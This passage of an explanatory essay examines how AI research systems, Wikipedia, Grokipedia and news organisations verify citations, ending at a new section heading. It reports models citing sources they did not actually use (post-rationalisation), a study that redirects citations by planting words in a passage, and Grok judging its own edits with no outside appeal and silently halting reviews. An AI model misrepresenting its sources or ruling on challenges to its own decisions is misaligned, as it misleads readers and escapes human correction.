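Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model given many retrieved passages divides its attention and mixes up facts from different sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems to find where errors begin. In these systems, several AI agents pass material along: a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A model judge compared sentences sampled at each stage with the material the agent had received, and checked whether the agent had kept the citations.

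Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the searcher also wrote summaries that merged all the documents found for a query, and these had a mistake rate of 62%. This fits the suspicion that mixing sources leads to errors. But nearly 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, and about two-thirds of those were citation mistakes rather than hallucinations. The supporting material existed, but the orchestrator had dropped the reference or relied on notes that never had one.

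Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and gave it the original snippets instead of another agent's notes. Recall rose by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, with no loss in report quality, but these gains are modest for a system with so many errors. The judge matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so its diagnosis of any one sentence is fairly rough.

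An AI system that stays close to its sources can nevertheless do better than Wikipedia. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, quotes results from a test of WikiCrow, a system that writes encyclopedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements from 240 pairs of articles without knowing which were WikiCrow's and which were Wikipedia's. They judged that the cited sources failed to support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. WikiCrow's developers ran the test, but the blind grading makes it fairer than most such comparisons.

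### Requiring the exact words

Wiki Education asks students for the source paragraph behind each claim. *Verifiable by Construction*, a clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (September 2026), applied a similar requirement to 14 models, including several released that year. The models received sections of four American medical guidelines and 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. They had to include a short, word-for-word quotation from the guideline with each clinical claim.

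The researchers first used software to confirm that the quoted words appeared in the section named, allowing for small differences in formatting. A model then judged, from only the question, claim and quotation, whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. On 70 test cases, its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports |
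|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the models could copy passages accurately but had more trouble choosing one that covered the whole claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but did not mention 12 weeks. Outright failures were rare, and nearly all of the shortfall came from missing details like this one.

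The missing detail was usually somewhere in the guideline. When another model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found evidence that raised the supported share from 37% to 85%. The low figure therefore means that a doctor with only the quotation could not confirm most of the claims and would have to open the guideline, not that the model made most of them up.

Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions from asking for "a SHORT verbatim passage" to asking for a passage that supports every point of the claim. Among claims with genuine quotations, the share that were fully supported then rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and the quotations became about a quarter longer. For Claude Opus 5, the share of all claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 54%, though part of that gain was luck, because its average over three runs with the old wording was 41%.

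Shorter sentences might also help. Quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. A sentence that states five facts needs evidence for each of them, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The study compared two ways of asking for quotations. It did not compare quoting with not quoting, so it can show only that the requirement makes some of a model's claims quicker to check, not that it makes them more accurate. The conditions were also easy, because the supplied material contained an answer to every question.

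### Tracing a number to the result behind it

Software can easily search a source for a number, but a match doesn't show that the source supports the claim. In the bridge example, the local history contains "1932", but as the year construction began.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common this kind of error is in scientific papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments, where the sources were the agents' result files and logs. Annotators labelled 211 reported results from 17 papers. They traced 158 to the right result. Of the other 53, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation that the paper presented as a mean, and six were not in the files. A simple search for the number accepted 87% to 95% of the untraceable claims.

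The researchers built a stricter checker that uses no language model. For each number in a paper, it finds matching values in the files and compares the words around them. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label the value in the file, the score is

S = |C ∩ E| ÷ √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

so a label scores well if it shares many words with the sentence and has few others. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers as decoys. It certifies the claim only if the score reaches 0.12 and the true number beats all the decoys. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749, which matched a value of 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and no decoy scored as high. Another reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker withheld its certificate.

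Annotators could trace 78 (92%) of the 85 claims that the checker certified. However, the checker certifies less than a quarter of all claims, and most of those it leaves uncertified are sound. A newsroom or company could use it to clear some numbers quickly but not to accuse an author of error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted almost all the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the checker accepted 7. On claims that neither method had been tuned on, combining the two worked best, and 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

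In a test on 99 papers, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the seven other late-2026 agents, including 14% from Claude Opus 5.5. These are minimum figures because the checker misses many good claims, but they suggest that some recent models keep track of their own results much better than others.

A developer who copies this method has to keep the records. A research agent could run a similar check on its web sources if it saved each figure it read, along with the table heading or sentence around it.

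### Checking software for Wikipedia's editors

Volunteers and researchers have also built software that checks Wikipedia's citations. SIDE, a system that Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2023, looks for citations that are unlikely to support their claims and suggests replacements from the web.

The volunteer editor Alaexis wrote a more recent tool that works inside the encyclopedia. The script, described in *AI Source Verification*, runs when an editor clicks a footnote. It fetches the source, sends the text and the claim to a language model, and returns a verdict of supported, partially supported or not supported, with an explanation. According to Alaexis, it detects about 70% of the citations that don't support their claims and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of those that do. The test set seems to have been small, since Alaexis mentions about 100 checks in Wikimedia Phabricator's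 *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*.

Those rates sound respectable, yet Alaexis warns that most of the script's alarms are false, because most citations are fine. The effect depends on how many bad citations there are to find. For 1,000 citations, with the false-alarm rate at its 15% ceiling, the arithmetic is:

| Citations that fail | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
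|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 5% | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| 25% | 175 | 113 | 61% |
| 50% | 350 | 75 | 82% |

Alaexis finds a real accuracy problem in one of every 20 to 50 references, which corresponds to the first two rows. If a quarter of citations fail, as Walden and colleagues' study of Wikipedia biographies suggested, the same script would be right more often than not. It would do even better on articles like those Wiki Education's detector flagged, where most cited sentences failed. An editor with limited time should therefore use the tool on suspicious text rather than random articles. An AI company could likewise check most closely the kinds of answer that have failed before.

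A Wikimedia Foundation researcher checked newcomers' citations by hand, and the foundation's prototype is meant to do this on a larger scale. It extracts the claim and the link, downloads the page, removes menus and other irrelevant content, and asks a model whether the text supports the claim. The main obstacle is getting the text. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, about 10% of new citations have no link or no clear claim, about 25% of sites block automated visits, and roughly another 10% hide the text behind a paywall or an extra click. As a result, almost half of the citations never reach the model for evaluation.

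In December 2025, editors made 78,460 edits that added a citation through Wikipedia's visual editor, so covering even half of them would still allow about 40,000 checks a month. The first model, with 770 million parameters, seemed too weak. A 20-billion-parameter model did reasonably well in a trial on 37 claims, though it tended to reject sound citations over minor details such as a singer's nationality. The team had not decided whether to show the verdicts to newcomers, who might be discouraged by a false alarm, or only to the experienced editors who review new changes. Alaexis's script, meanwhile, had 14 active users.

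AI companies would have easier access to sources, since a research agent has already opened the page it cites and could keep a copy for the check. False alarms would be harder to handle. On Wikipedia, an editor looks at the source and dismisses a false alarm, but an assistant that acts on every alarm by itself would delete many true, well-sourced sentences.

### A supporting source that the model did not use

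Even when a cited source supports a claim, the model may have got the claim from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model can take the answer from a retrieved document and cite that document. It can also generate the answer from its training, then look for a document that agrees and cite that, which researchers call post-rationalisation.

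*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes a way to detect when a model cites retrieved passages but answers from memory. If the passages say that a bridge opened in 1935, the researchers change the date throughout, say to 1961, and ask again. A model that now answers 1961 took the date from the passages, while one that still answers 1935 relied on its memory. Across six small open models, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the method could classify. The rate depends on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. In the four larger models, claims from memory carried a citation at least 89% of the time, about as often as claims from the passages.

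Abbas and colleagues also report that software for checking support did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. They attribute this to the nature of the problem, which is right for ordinary use, because a support check has nothing to detect if the cited page agrees with the claim. Their own experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation. After the dates had changed, the cited page contradicted the remembered answer, and a good checker should have noticed, but the small models they used as checkers did not.

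Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried to change a model's citations without changing the facts in its sources. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. This method worked on 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and on 3% in a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained with rewards for correct answers were no better. The models in both studies are far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so the rates for those assistants could be quite different.

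A source can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to confirm a date, because a reliable page that gives the date is good evidence however the model found it. Wikipedia's policy doesn't require editors to say where they first learned a fact either. But when sources disagree, a supporting citation can hide an error. If five retrieved pages say that a bridge opened in 1935 and one says 1932, a model that learned 1932 in training can cite the one page that agrees. Citation precision and recall would both be perfect. To find the error, someone would have to compare the answer with the retrieved pages it didn't cite. Readers never see those pages, but the company that runs the system could save and check them.

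## Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia on source quality and public dispute

A support check cannot establish which source to believe when sources disagree. Wikipedia's editors handle these conflicts partly by rating the sources they argue about most and partly by keeping their arguments public. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, took much of its text from Wikipedia, but the language model Grok chooses its sources and decides on changes. Researchers can therefore compare the two encyclopedias' articles on the same topics, but only loosely, because Grokipedia's articles also differ in length and sometimes in slant.

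### How editors rate a source

Wikipedia's editors kept having the same arguments about the same newspapers and websites, so they began recording the outcomes in a public table, the Perennial Sources list. Most of the arguments take place on a public noticeboard, where participants bring evidence such as stories an outlet got wrong and whether it corrected them. For a formal decision, they open a request for comment, which usually runs for about a month. An editor who stayed out of the discussion then writes up the result, and is supposed to weigh the arguments, not count votes. A source qualifies for the list after one request for comment or at least two substantial discussions. Its entry links to those discussions, and a new discussion can overturn the rating.

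The main ratings are:

- Generally reliable: editors can normally cite the source on subjects it knows about.
- No consensus: editors disagree, or the answer depends on the subject.
- Generally unreliable: editors should normally avoid the source, though they may still cite it for, say, an organisation's description of itself.
- Deprecated: editors have agreed to discourage the source altogether, and the software usually warns anyone who tries to add it. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, became the first in 2017.
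- Blacklisted: the software refuses to save a new link to the site, usually because people had been spamming it.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) counts 880 web domains on the list and notes that editors do not enforce it strictly. The list is also far from complete. It would probably omit the careless tourist website in the bridge example, because editors would not have argued about that site more than once, so an editor would have to judge it without the list's help.

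### The page history and the talk page

Suppose an editor changes the bridge's opening date from 1932 to 1935, citing a newspaper, and a second editor changes it back. The page history records both edits, with the time, the account and any note the editor left. By custom, the two editors should stop undoing each other's work and discuss the date on the talk page, where others can join in. The discussion stays there or in an archive. Someone who consults the local history three years later can check whether editors have already considered it.

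Most readers probably never open either page. Those who do can learn that a date was disputed, which they couldn't tell from the finished sentence, and see who decided it and on what evidence.

### How Grokipedia makes and changes articles

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that Musk, who considered Wikipedia too liberal, said programmers had told Grok to go through its million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Wikipedia's licence allows this if the copier gives credit. Grokipedia had about 885,000 articles at launch, and 56% of those that Triedman and Mantzarlis collected carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also contained copied text, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

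Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and pages where Wikipedia's editors had recently undone one another's changes. Rewriting was also more common among articles on Wikipedia's own list of controversial topics, where 93% lacked the credit notice, compared with about 44% of articles overall.

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can highlight a passage and propose a change through a form. Grok decides whether to accept it, and the decision appears in a log on the article. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), a volunteer who has made more than 100 suggestions describes citing sources and trying to persuade the AI to change its mind. Grok also proposes changes, and by early 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to *Grok Is Now Editing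 Itself* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

The log records the reasons for Grok's decisions. Grok once proposed adding to the entry on the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the idea as "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance", an argument that would be familiar to a Wikipedia editor. In this respect the log is better than Wikipedia's page history, where editors often leave no explanation. But Grok writes the entries, is the main proposer of edits and judges the proposals, so a reader who thinks a judgement is wrong has nobody else to ask.

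The log was also unreliable. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. After what appears to have been a mass rewrite on 14 March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted reappeared as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found", because the software could no longer find the text they referred to. Nine of ten accepted changes to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales were now marked as rejected, although their content appeared to be in the article.

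Grok stopped deciding on suggestions around 24 April, without any announcement. Readers kept submitting them, and 13,002 were waiting by August. Almost all suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had approved about three-quarters of these before the freeze. To find out whether the articles had changed, DiResta and Robertson had to compare copies saved by the Wayback Machine, an outside web archive. None of the roughly 480 pages they compared had changed. On Wikipedia, they could have quickly checked the page histories instead.

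Grokipedia began processing suggestions again in late September 2026. It then introduced a redesigned page of live edits, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). For the newsletter *Briefing* (Silverman, 2026), Mantzarlis then checked ten countries whose leaders had changed since the freeze and found that eight pages named the wrong head of government. Grokipedia still listed Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister more than two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him, a change Wikipedia had made the same day. Because Mantzarlis chose countries with new leaders, the results show how quickly Grokipedia catches up but provide little evidence of its accuracy on older facts.

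In November, Adair found that the site showed readers' requests and their outcomes but still disclosed much less than Wikipedia about who changes what.

### What Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole encyclopedia, in the three days after its launch and matched them by title with Wikipedia's. They then looked up the cited domains on Wikipedia's list and in a set of reliability scores from 0 to 1 that Lin and colleagues had built by combining several sets of expert ratings.

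| Share of all citations that go to | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Sources that they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Sources that they have blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Domains that score 0.6 or more on the separate scale | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia, so its lower share of reliable sources doesn't mean it cited fewer of them. Of every 100 citations on Wikipedia, 13 went to generally reliable sources and 3 to generally unreliable ones. Grokipedia had nearly 200 citations for every 100 on Wikipedia, with about 15 going to generally reliable sources and 11 to generally unreliable ones. Many of its additional citations went to sources the list doesn't rate. A reader who checks only one footnote is worse off with Grokipedia, but a researcher willing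 to sort through them all may find something useful.

On controversial topics, 85.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one generally unreliable source, but this figure depends heavily on how many citations an article has. If each citation independently has a 2.9% chance of being to an unreliable source, an article with 20 citations has a 44% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.971²⁰). With 40 equally reliable citations, the chance is 69%. The shares in the table don't depend on the number of citations in this way.

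Blacklisted sources appeared in 21.7% of Grokipedia's controversial articles, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia, according to a summary by Mantzarlis quoted in DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Wikipedia's software blocks new links to those sites, so the gap shows that the block works but is weaker evidence about the judgement of Wikipedia's editors.

Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies. The paper discloses this and states that the work was independent, and the researchers published their data and code so that others could repeat the counts. The counts describe Grokipedia as it was in October 2025, and it has since grown to more than six million articles.

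### More citations, but fewer for each thousand words

*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Its April 2026 version compares 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia, and finds significantly fewer references per word on Grokipedia.

Length explains part of the difference. If a Wikipedia article has 20 citations in 1,000 words and Grokipedia's version has 40 in 3,000, Grokipedia's version has twice as many citations but only about 13 per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 20. Grokipedia's articles are longer. Among those without the credit notice, the median outline was 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's.

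The choice of articles matters as well. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, studied 72 pairs from among Wikipedia's 100 most-revised articles, on subjects such as the United States and Lionel Messi. In that group Grokipedia had fewer citations even before allowing for length:

| Average per article | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 11,439 | 14,241 |
| Citations | 493 | 321 |
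| Citations per 1,000 words | 47.8 | 22.4 |

Grokipedia's citations rose by about 20 for every additional 1,000 words, while Wikipedia's rate varied greatly between articles. Famous Wikipedia articles have collected hundreds of references over many years, more than Grokipedia's versions have. An ordinary Wikipedia article is short and may have only a handful, so a much longer Grokipedia version easily has more. Ordinary articles probably make up most of a count of nearly 900,000, while the two smaller studies consist mostly of famous ones.

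The rate per 1,000 words is more useful than the total for checking a particular sentence, because it gives a rough idea of how much of the text has a source nearby. It is only rough because five footnotes on one sentence raise the rate as much as one footnote on each of five sentences. Neither measure shows whether the sources support the text. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, followed a Grokipedia citation for the death of the singer Feist's father to a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs. The ranking did not mention his death, and he was still alive that year.

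### Is Wikipedia's list a fair yardstick?

Musk complains that Wikipedia is an extension of "legacy media propaganda". If its editors lean to the left, they may forgive errors in a left-leaning newspaper that they would hold against a right-leaning one, and their ratings of sources will then pass the bias on to every article that follows them. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, has made a similar case and called for source blacklists to be abolished. In 2026 editors banned him after he recruited followers to help change the rules on balance. Britta Gustafson, an editor for 25 years, argued in Techdirt that Sanger's campaign, though not his proposal, broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. She also argued that the existing rules already let anyone willing to do the research write balanced articles.

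On this view, a study that marks Grokipedia down for citing sources on Wikipedia's list mostly measures how far Grokipedia has moved away from Wikipedia, as it was built to do. The objection is fair when applied to the list, and Triedman and Mantzarlis themselves treat the ratings as a rough guide to one community's norms.

Grokipedia also does worse on the separate scale, which Wikipedia's editors did not set, and this is the best reply to the objection that the editors' ratings favor Wikipedia. Grokipedia's share of citations to reliable sources is 39% lower than Wikipedia's by the editors' ratings and 22% lower by the separate scores. The two measures use different cutoffs for reliability, so the comparison is inexact, but some of the larger gap may reflect Wikipedia's own preferences. A critic could add that the experts behind the separate scores share the editors' outlook. Ratings by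 people with different politics would help settle that. Neither measure covers most of the citations on either site.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had a language model sort nearly 60,000 citations by type instead of using ratings. Academic work accounted for 32% of Wikipedia's citations and 9% of Grokipedia's. Posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material accounted for 0.9% of Wikipedia's and 5.5% of Grokipedia's. Human checkers agreed with the model on 81 of 100 citations, which is good enough for differences this large. Triedman and Mantzarlis report the opposite for academic sources, with 19 academic domains among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. However, their method counts websites and would miss much of the scholarship that Wikipedia cites as books. The 72 famous articles also cite an unusually large amount of scholarship. The finding on user-generated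 material is better supported, since both studies found more of it on Grokipedia.

Some of Grok's source choices are hard to defend by anyone's standards. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and linked to 1,050 user conversations with Grok. Its entry on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt took a statement about a food contamination scandal from a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok had ended its answer by calling the material partly speculative. This is circular sourcing, in which a claim appears to be confirmed by a source that traces back to the claim's own author, and it would be just as bad whatever the chatbot's politics. Such cases are rare, however. Domains with the lowest reliability scores received 12,522 citations, or about 0.03% of the total.

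Political leaning is a separate question from source quality, because a newspaper's politics do not show how often it gets facts wrong. Yasseri and Mohammadi found that Grokipedia's articles fall into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and one very different. In the second group, the news sources cited most often had shifted to the right, mainly in articles on history and religion and on literature and art. This could mean that Grok introduced a bias or that it offset one, and the shift alone does not show which.

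Grokipedia's promise of fuller articles also has some merit. Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in its 5,600-word entry on his career and none in Wikipedia's 700-word entry. But he also found that Wikipedia's entry gave too much space to trivial events and too little to larger ones, and included no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find material they have missed. Grok would be useful for this because it draws on many sources, provided a person checked each one before citing it.

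### Rating sources in an AI system

An AI company could give its assistant a list of source ratings like Wikipedia's and have it prefer the higher-rated sources when pages disagree. The company would need to publish the list, because users can't see the assistant applying it. Wikipedia's page history shows which sources editors have removed, but an assistant can discard a low-rated page before it starts writing, and the user will never know that the page existed. The company could show, on request, which pages the assistant discarded and what rating each had. Outsiders could then compare the ratings with other people's, as Triedman and Mantzarlis did.

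Each rating should come with reasons that someone outside the company can check, such as specific false stories and whether the publisher corrected them, not just a label like "too partisan". The reasons should also state which subjects the rating covers, since a newspaper can be reliable on football but careless about vaccines. A political party's website is a poor source on its opponents but a good one on what the party promises.

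Most web sources will have no reliability rating. If the system treats unrated sources as bad ones, it will prefer a national newspaper that mentioned a bridge once over a local historian who spent years studying it. Wikipedia leaves these cases to an editor's judgement. An assistant could say that it does not know the unrated source's record and show the reader both sources' dates for the bridge.

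A publisher or reader who thinks a rating is wrong also needs a way to appeal. On Wikipedia, the appeal is another public discussion. This favours people with spare time and may disadvantage those whose views are unpopular there, but someone other than the person who started the dispute makes the ruling. On Grokipedia, Grok reviews challenges to its own decisions, and for five months the site accepted requests without deciding any. A company should not let the model that proposed a rating decide the appeal. It would also need to put a named team in charge of appeals, set a deadline for answering them, and keep the original ruling on record when a later one replaces it.

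## Checking before publication: the false General Electric story and the Relotius fabrications

A publisher with a good record can still get a story wrong, so news organisations also check individual stories before publication. In 2011 the Associated Press skipped a check required by its own standards and falsely told subscribers that General Electric was giving $3.2 billion to the US government. *Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine, printed one reporter's fabrications for years despite having an unusually large checking department. Both cases are relevant to AI systems in which one model checks another's work.

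### A hoax on the wire

On 13 April 2011 the Associated Press reported that General Electric, under criticism for how little tax it paid, would repay its entire tax refund. The story came from a fake press release on a website that copied the look of the company's press site, with one extra letter in the address. According to iMediaEthics' *AP, Dow Jones Duped by Fake GE Press Release*, the protest group US Uncut sent the release with support from the Yes Men, activists who impersonate companies. The agency sent out a kill notice 35 minutes after the story, according to Memmott's *AP Kills Story Based On Fake Press Release About GE's Taxes*.

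The release should have worried anyone who read to the end. CJR's *The AP Falls For a Bogus Press Release* (2011) quotes a passage in which the chief executive supposedly says, "All seven of our foreign tax havens are entirely legal." The refund itself was also doubtful, because a week earlier, Memmott notes, the *Washington Post* and the investigative newsroom ProPublica had reported that General Electric would get no refund for 2010. Calling the company on a number that didn't come from the fake site would have exposed the hoax. The AP's business editor, Hal Ritter, admitted that it "did not follow its own standards" for verifying a press release.

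A Yes Men spokesman, quoted in The Nation's *Yes Men, US Uncut Behind GE Hoax*, said the hoaxers design their lies so that people recognise them almost instantly. Other newsrooms have made the same mistake. Reuters fell for a fake release about the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009, and the American broadcaster NPR fell for one about a pro-Israel lobby group in 2010.

### The agency's rules on sources

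Under its current rules, the Associated Press never publishes a press release in its original form. Staff may use facts and quotations from it, but they must judge whether it is credible, add information from other sources and credit the release.

The agency also requires attribution for anything that someone could reasonably dispute. Staff should give the source's full name and enough detail to show why the source is credible. The General Electric story attributed its claim by reporting that the company had "announced" the repayment, but the company had announced nothing. A link under an AI assistant's answer has the same weakness, because it shows which page the claim supposedly came from but not who is responsible for that page.

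Readers can't judge an anonymous source for themselves, so the rules for using one are stricter. A reporter may use such a source only for information that is vital to the story and that nobody will provide on the record, and never for opinion or speculation. The source must be reliable and in a position to know the information directly. A manager must learn who the source is and approve the material before the reporter submits the story. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity.

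The agency routinely requires more than one source in these cases, and staff should hold the story while they look for another. It makes a rare exception for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question. If the anonymous source spoke to another news organisation, staff must try to get the information on the record or at least confirm it through their own reporting.

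### When a second source is independent

A second source adds little if it got its information from the first. In the General Electric case, an editor looking for confirmation could soon have found several other names attached to the story:

| Possible second source | Where its information came from | Independent of the fake release? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes and Yahoo News | The Associated Press story | No |
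| Dow Jones, another news service | The fake release | No |
| A follow-up release in which US Uncut welcomed the company's "change of heart" | The hoaxers | No |
| General Electric's press office | The company | Yes |
| The earlier *Washington Post* and ProPublica report | Reporting from before the hoax | Yes |

The first three rows would have looked like a well-confirmed story. Either of the last two could have stopped it.

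Anonymous sources make it harder to see when two accounts share an origin. Two officials who heard the same rumour from the same colleague satisfy a rule that requires two sources, but they provide no more evidence than one. The reporter has to ask each of them how they know.

### How a magazine checks a story line by line

In December 2018 *Der Spiegel* revealed that Claas Relotius, one of its most admired reporters, had falsified or invented many of his articles. He had written or contributed to about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website and had won around 40 prizes. The magazine appointed one outside journalist and two of its own staff to a commission, which published its findings in *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). Relotius refused to speak to the commission, so its account comes from his colleagues and the documents. The outside member later wrote in *The Relotius Scandal* (Organization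 of News Ombudsmen) that the magazine found it easier to be open because a new editor-in-chief was about to take over and the scandal had happened under his predecessors.

The magazine's checkers work in its documentation department, which had about 80 staff, about 50 of whom verified articles. It was by far the largest such department at any German publication. Writers were supposed to mark the sources of their facts on the manuscript and attach the documents, sorted and highlighted. A checker who specialised in the subject then compared the text with those documents and other references, and corrected errors or asked the writer about them.

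Suppose a feature says that a bridge is 240 metres long, that it opened in 1935, and that an old engineer wept while describing the opening to the reporter. The checker can look up the length and the year, and can perhaps confirm that the engineer exists and is old enough, but only the reporter and the engineer know whether he wept.

*Der Spiegel*'s rules allowed for this. Checkers applied softer criteria to reportage, features built from scenes the reporter has witnessed, and spent less effort on its descriptions of places and people's surroundings. In *advice for der spiegel*, ayjay quotes the magazine's claim to review "the accuracy of every fact stated in an article" and its admission, almost immediately afterward, that on-the-ground reporting rested on trust. Checkers could also be left only four hours to review a long piece that had taken the reporter weeks.

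### How Relotius got past the checkers

Relotius put many of his inventions where the checkers would not look. When something was contradictory or impossible to verify, he said he had seen it himself or read it in files on location. He also steered the checkers by asking them to look again at a minor point he said he wasn't sure of, and telling them not to bother with another because he had it from the local police.

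Relotius was also careful with others who might have caught him. He told editors early about his difficulties with a story, and he answered a suspicious reader so graciously that she dropped her objections. He kept critical letters out of the magazine and tried to stop at least six stories from appearing online or in English, presumably because people who knew the places he described might read them.

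Der Spiegel had weakened its own check on Relotius's department, which produced the long reportages. In other departments, specialists checked stories in their own fields. In his, one checker, helped by a part-time colleague, covered all subjects and all parts of the world. Other checkers noticed that manuscripts came back from this checker with unusually few corrections. When the documentation department rechecked Relotius's articles after the scandal, it found errors the checker had missed that were glaring even by the softer standards for reportage.

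One of Relotius's short pieces shows how a non-independent source can mislead a checker. In 2015 he wrote about an Englishwoman who had kept a First World War shell at home as a vase. She existed and had spoken to him briefly, but he had apparently copied many details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the shell was still live. A checker who compared his text with those newspapers would have found the same claim in both. After a simple web search, a reader emailed a detailed list of errors to the magazine's editor-in-chief and the head of the department, but nobody replied.

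Two years later, a team from the magazine's television company looked in Iraq for two boys whom Relotius had described as brothers. They found one and learned that the two probably weren't brothers and that other details were wrong. Relotius came to the editing room and explained the discrepancies away. The team didn't pursue the matter, partly because they assumed the documentation department had checked his article.

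### What a colleague did that the checkers had not

In November 2018, Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, worked on a story with Relotius. Moreno wrote about migrants crossing Mexico, and Relotius about an armed militia waiting for them in Arizona. Moreno saw the photographs chosen for the article and discovered that a militiaman Relotius called Chris Jaeger had appeared in the *New York Times* as Chris Maloof. He emailed the checker, who replied that his job was to verify the text in the normal way and that beyond that he had to believe the writer.

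Moreno then took his evidence to the head of the department, who passed it to Relotius and asked for a written reply, which gave him time to make up new explanations. The commission criticised the editors for doing no research of their own, when a message to Maloof's public Instagram account might have been enough. Two weeks after Moreno's first call, the magazine printed a cover story with passages by Relotius from the Pacific island nation of Kiribati, where he had never been.

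Moreno drove about 700 kilometres to Arizona and showed a photograph of Relotius to one of the militiamen in the story, who said on video that he didn't know him. Relotius answered with an email from the man's wife, which he had altered so that it seemed to prove the two men had met. The incoming editor-in-chief found it persuasive. To show how easily Relotius could have faked his evidence, Moreno had a friend open an email account with an address one digit different from another supposed militiaman's. The friend used it to send the editors an absurd message vouching for everything Relotius had said. A few days later the company opened Relotius's work account and found the forgery, and he confessed.

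Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism told Bangor Daily News (2018) that checking of this kind can catch inaccuracies but isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. The heads of the documentation department, however, concluded that very careful work could have exposed Relotius if the checkers had been sceptical of his assurances. Both views can be right, because checkers can't look up what a boy in an Iraqi prison said, but many small errors in an article's checkable facts are a good reason to doubt the rest.

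### Two checkers and the errors they share

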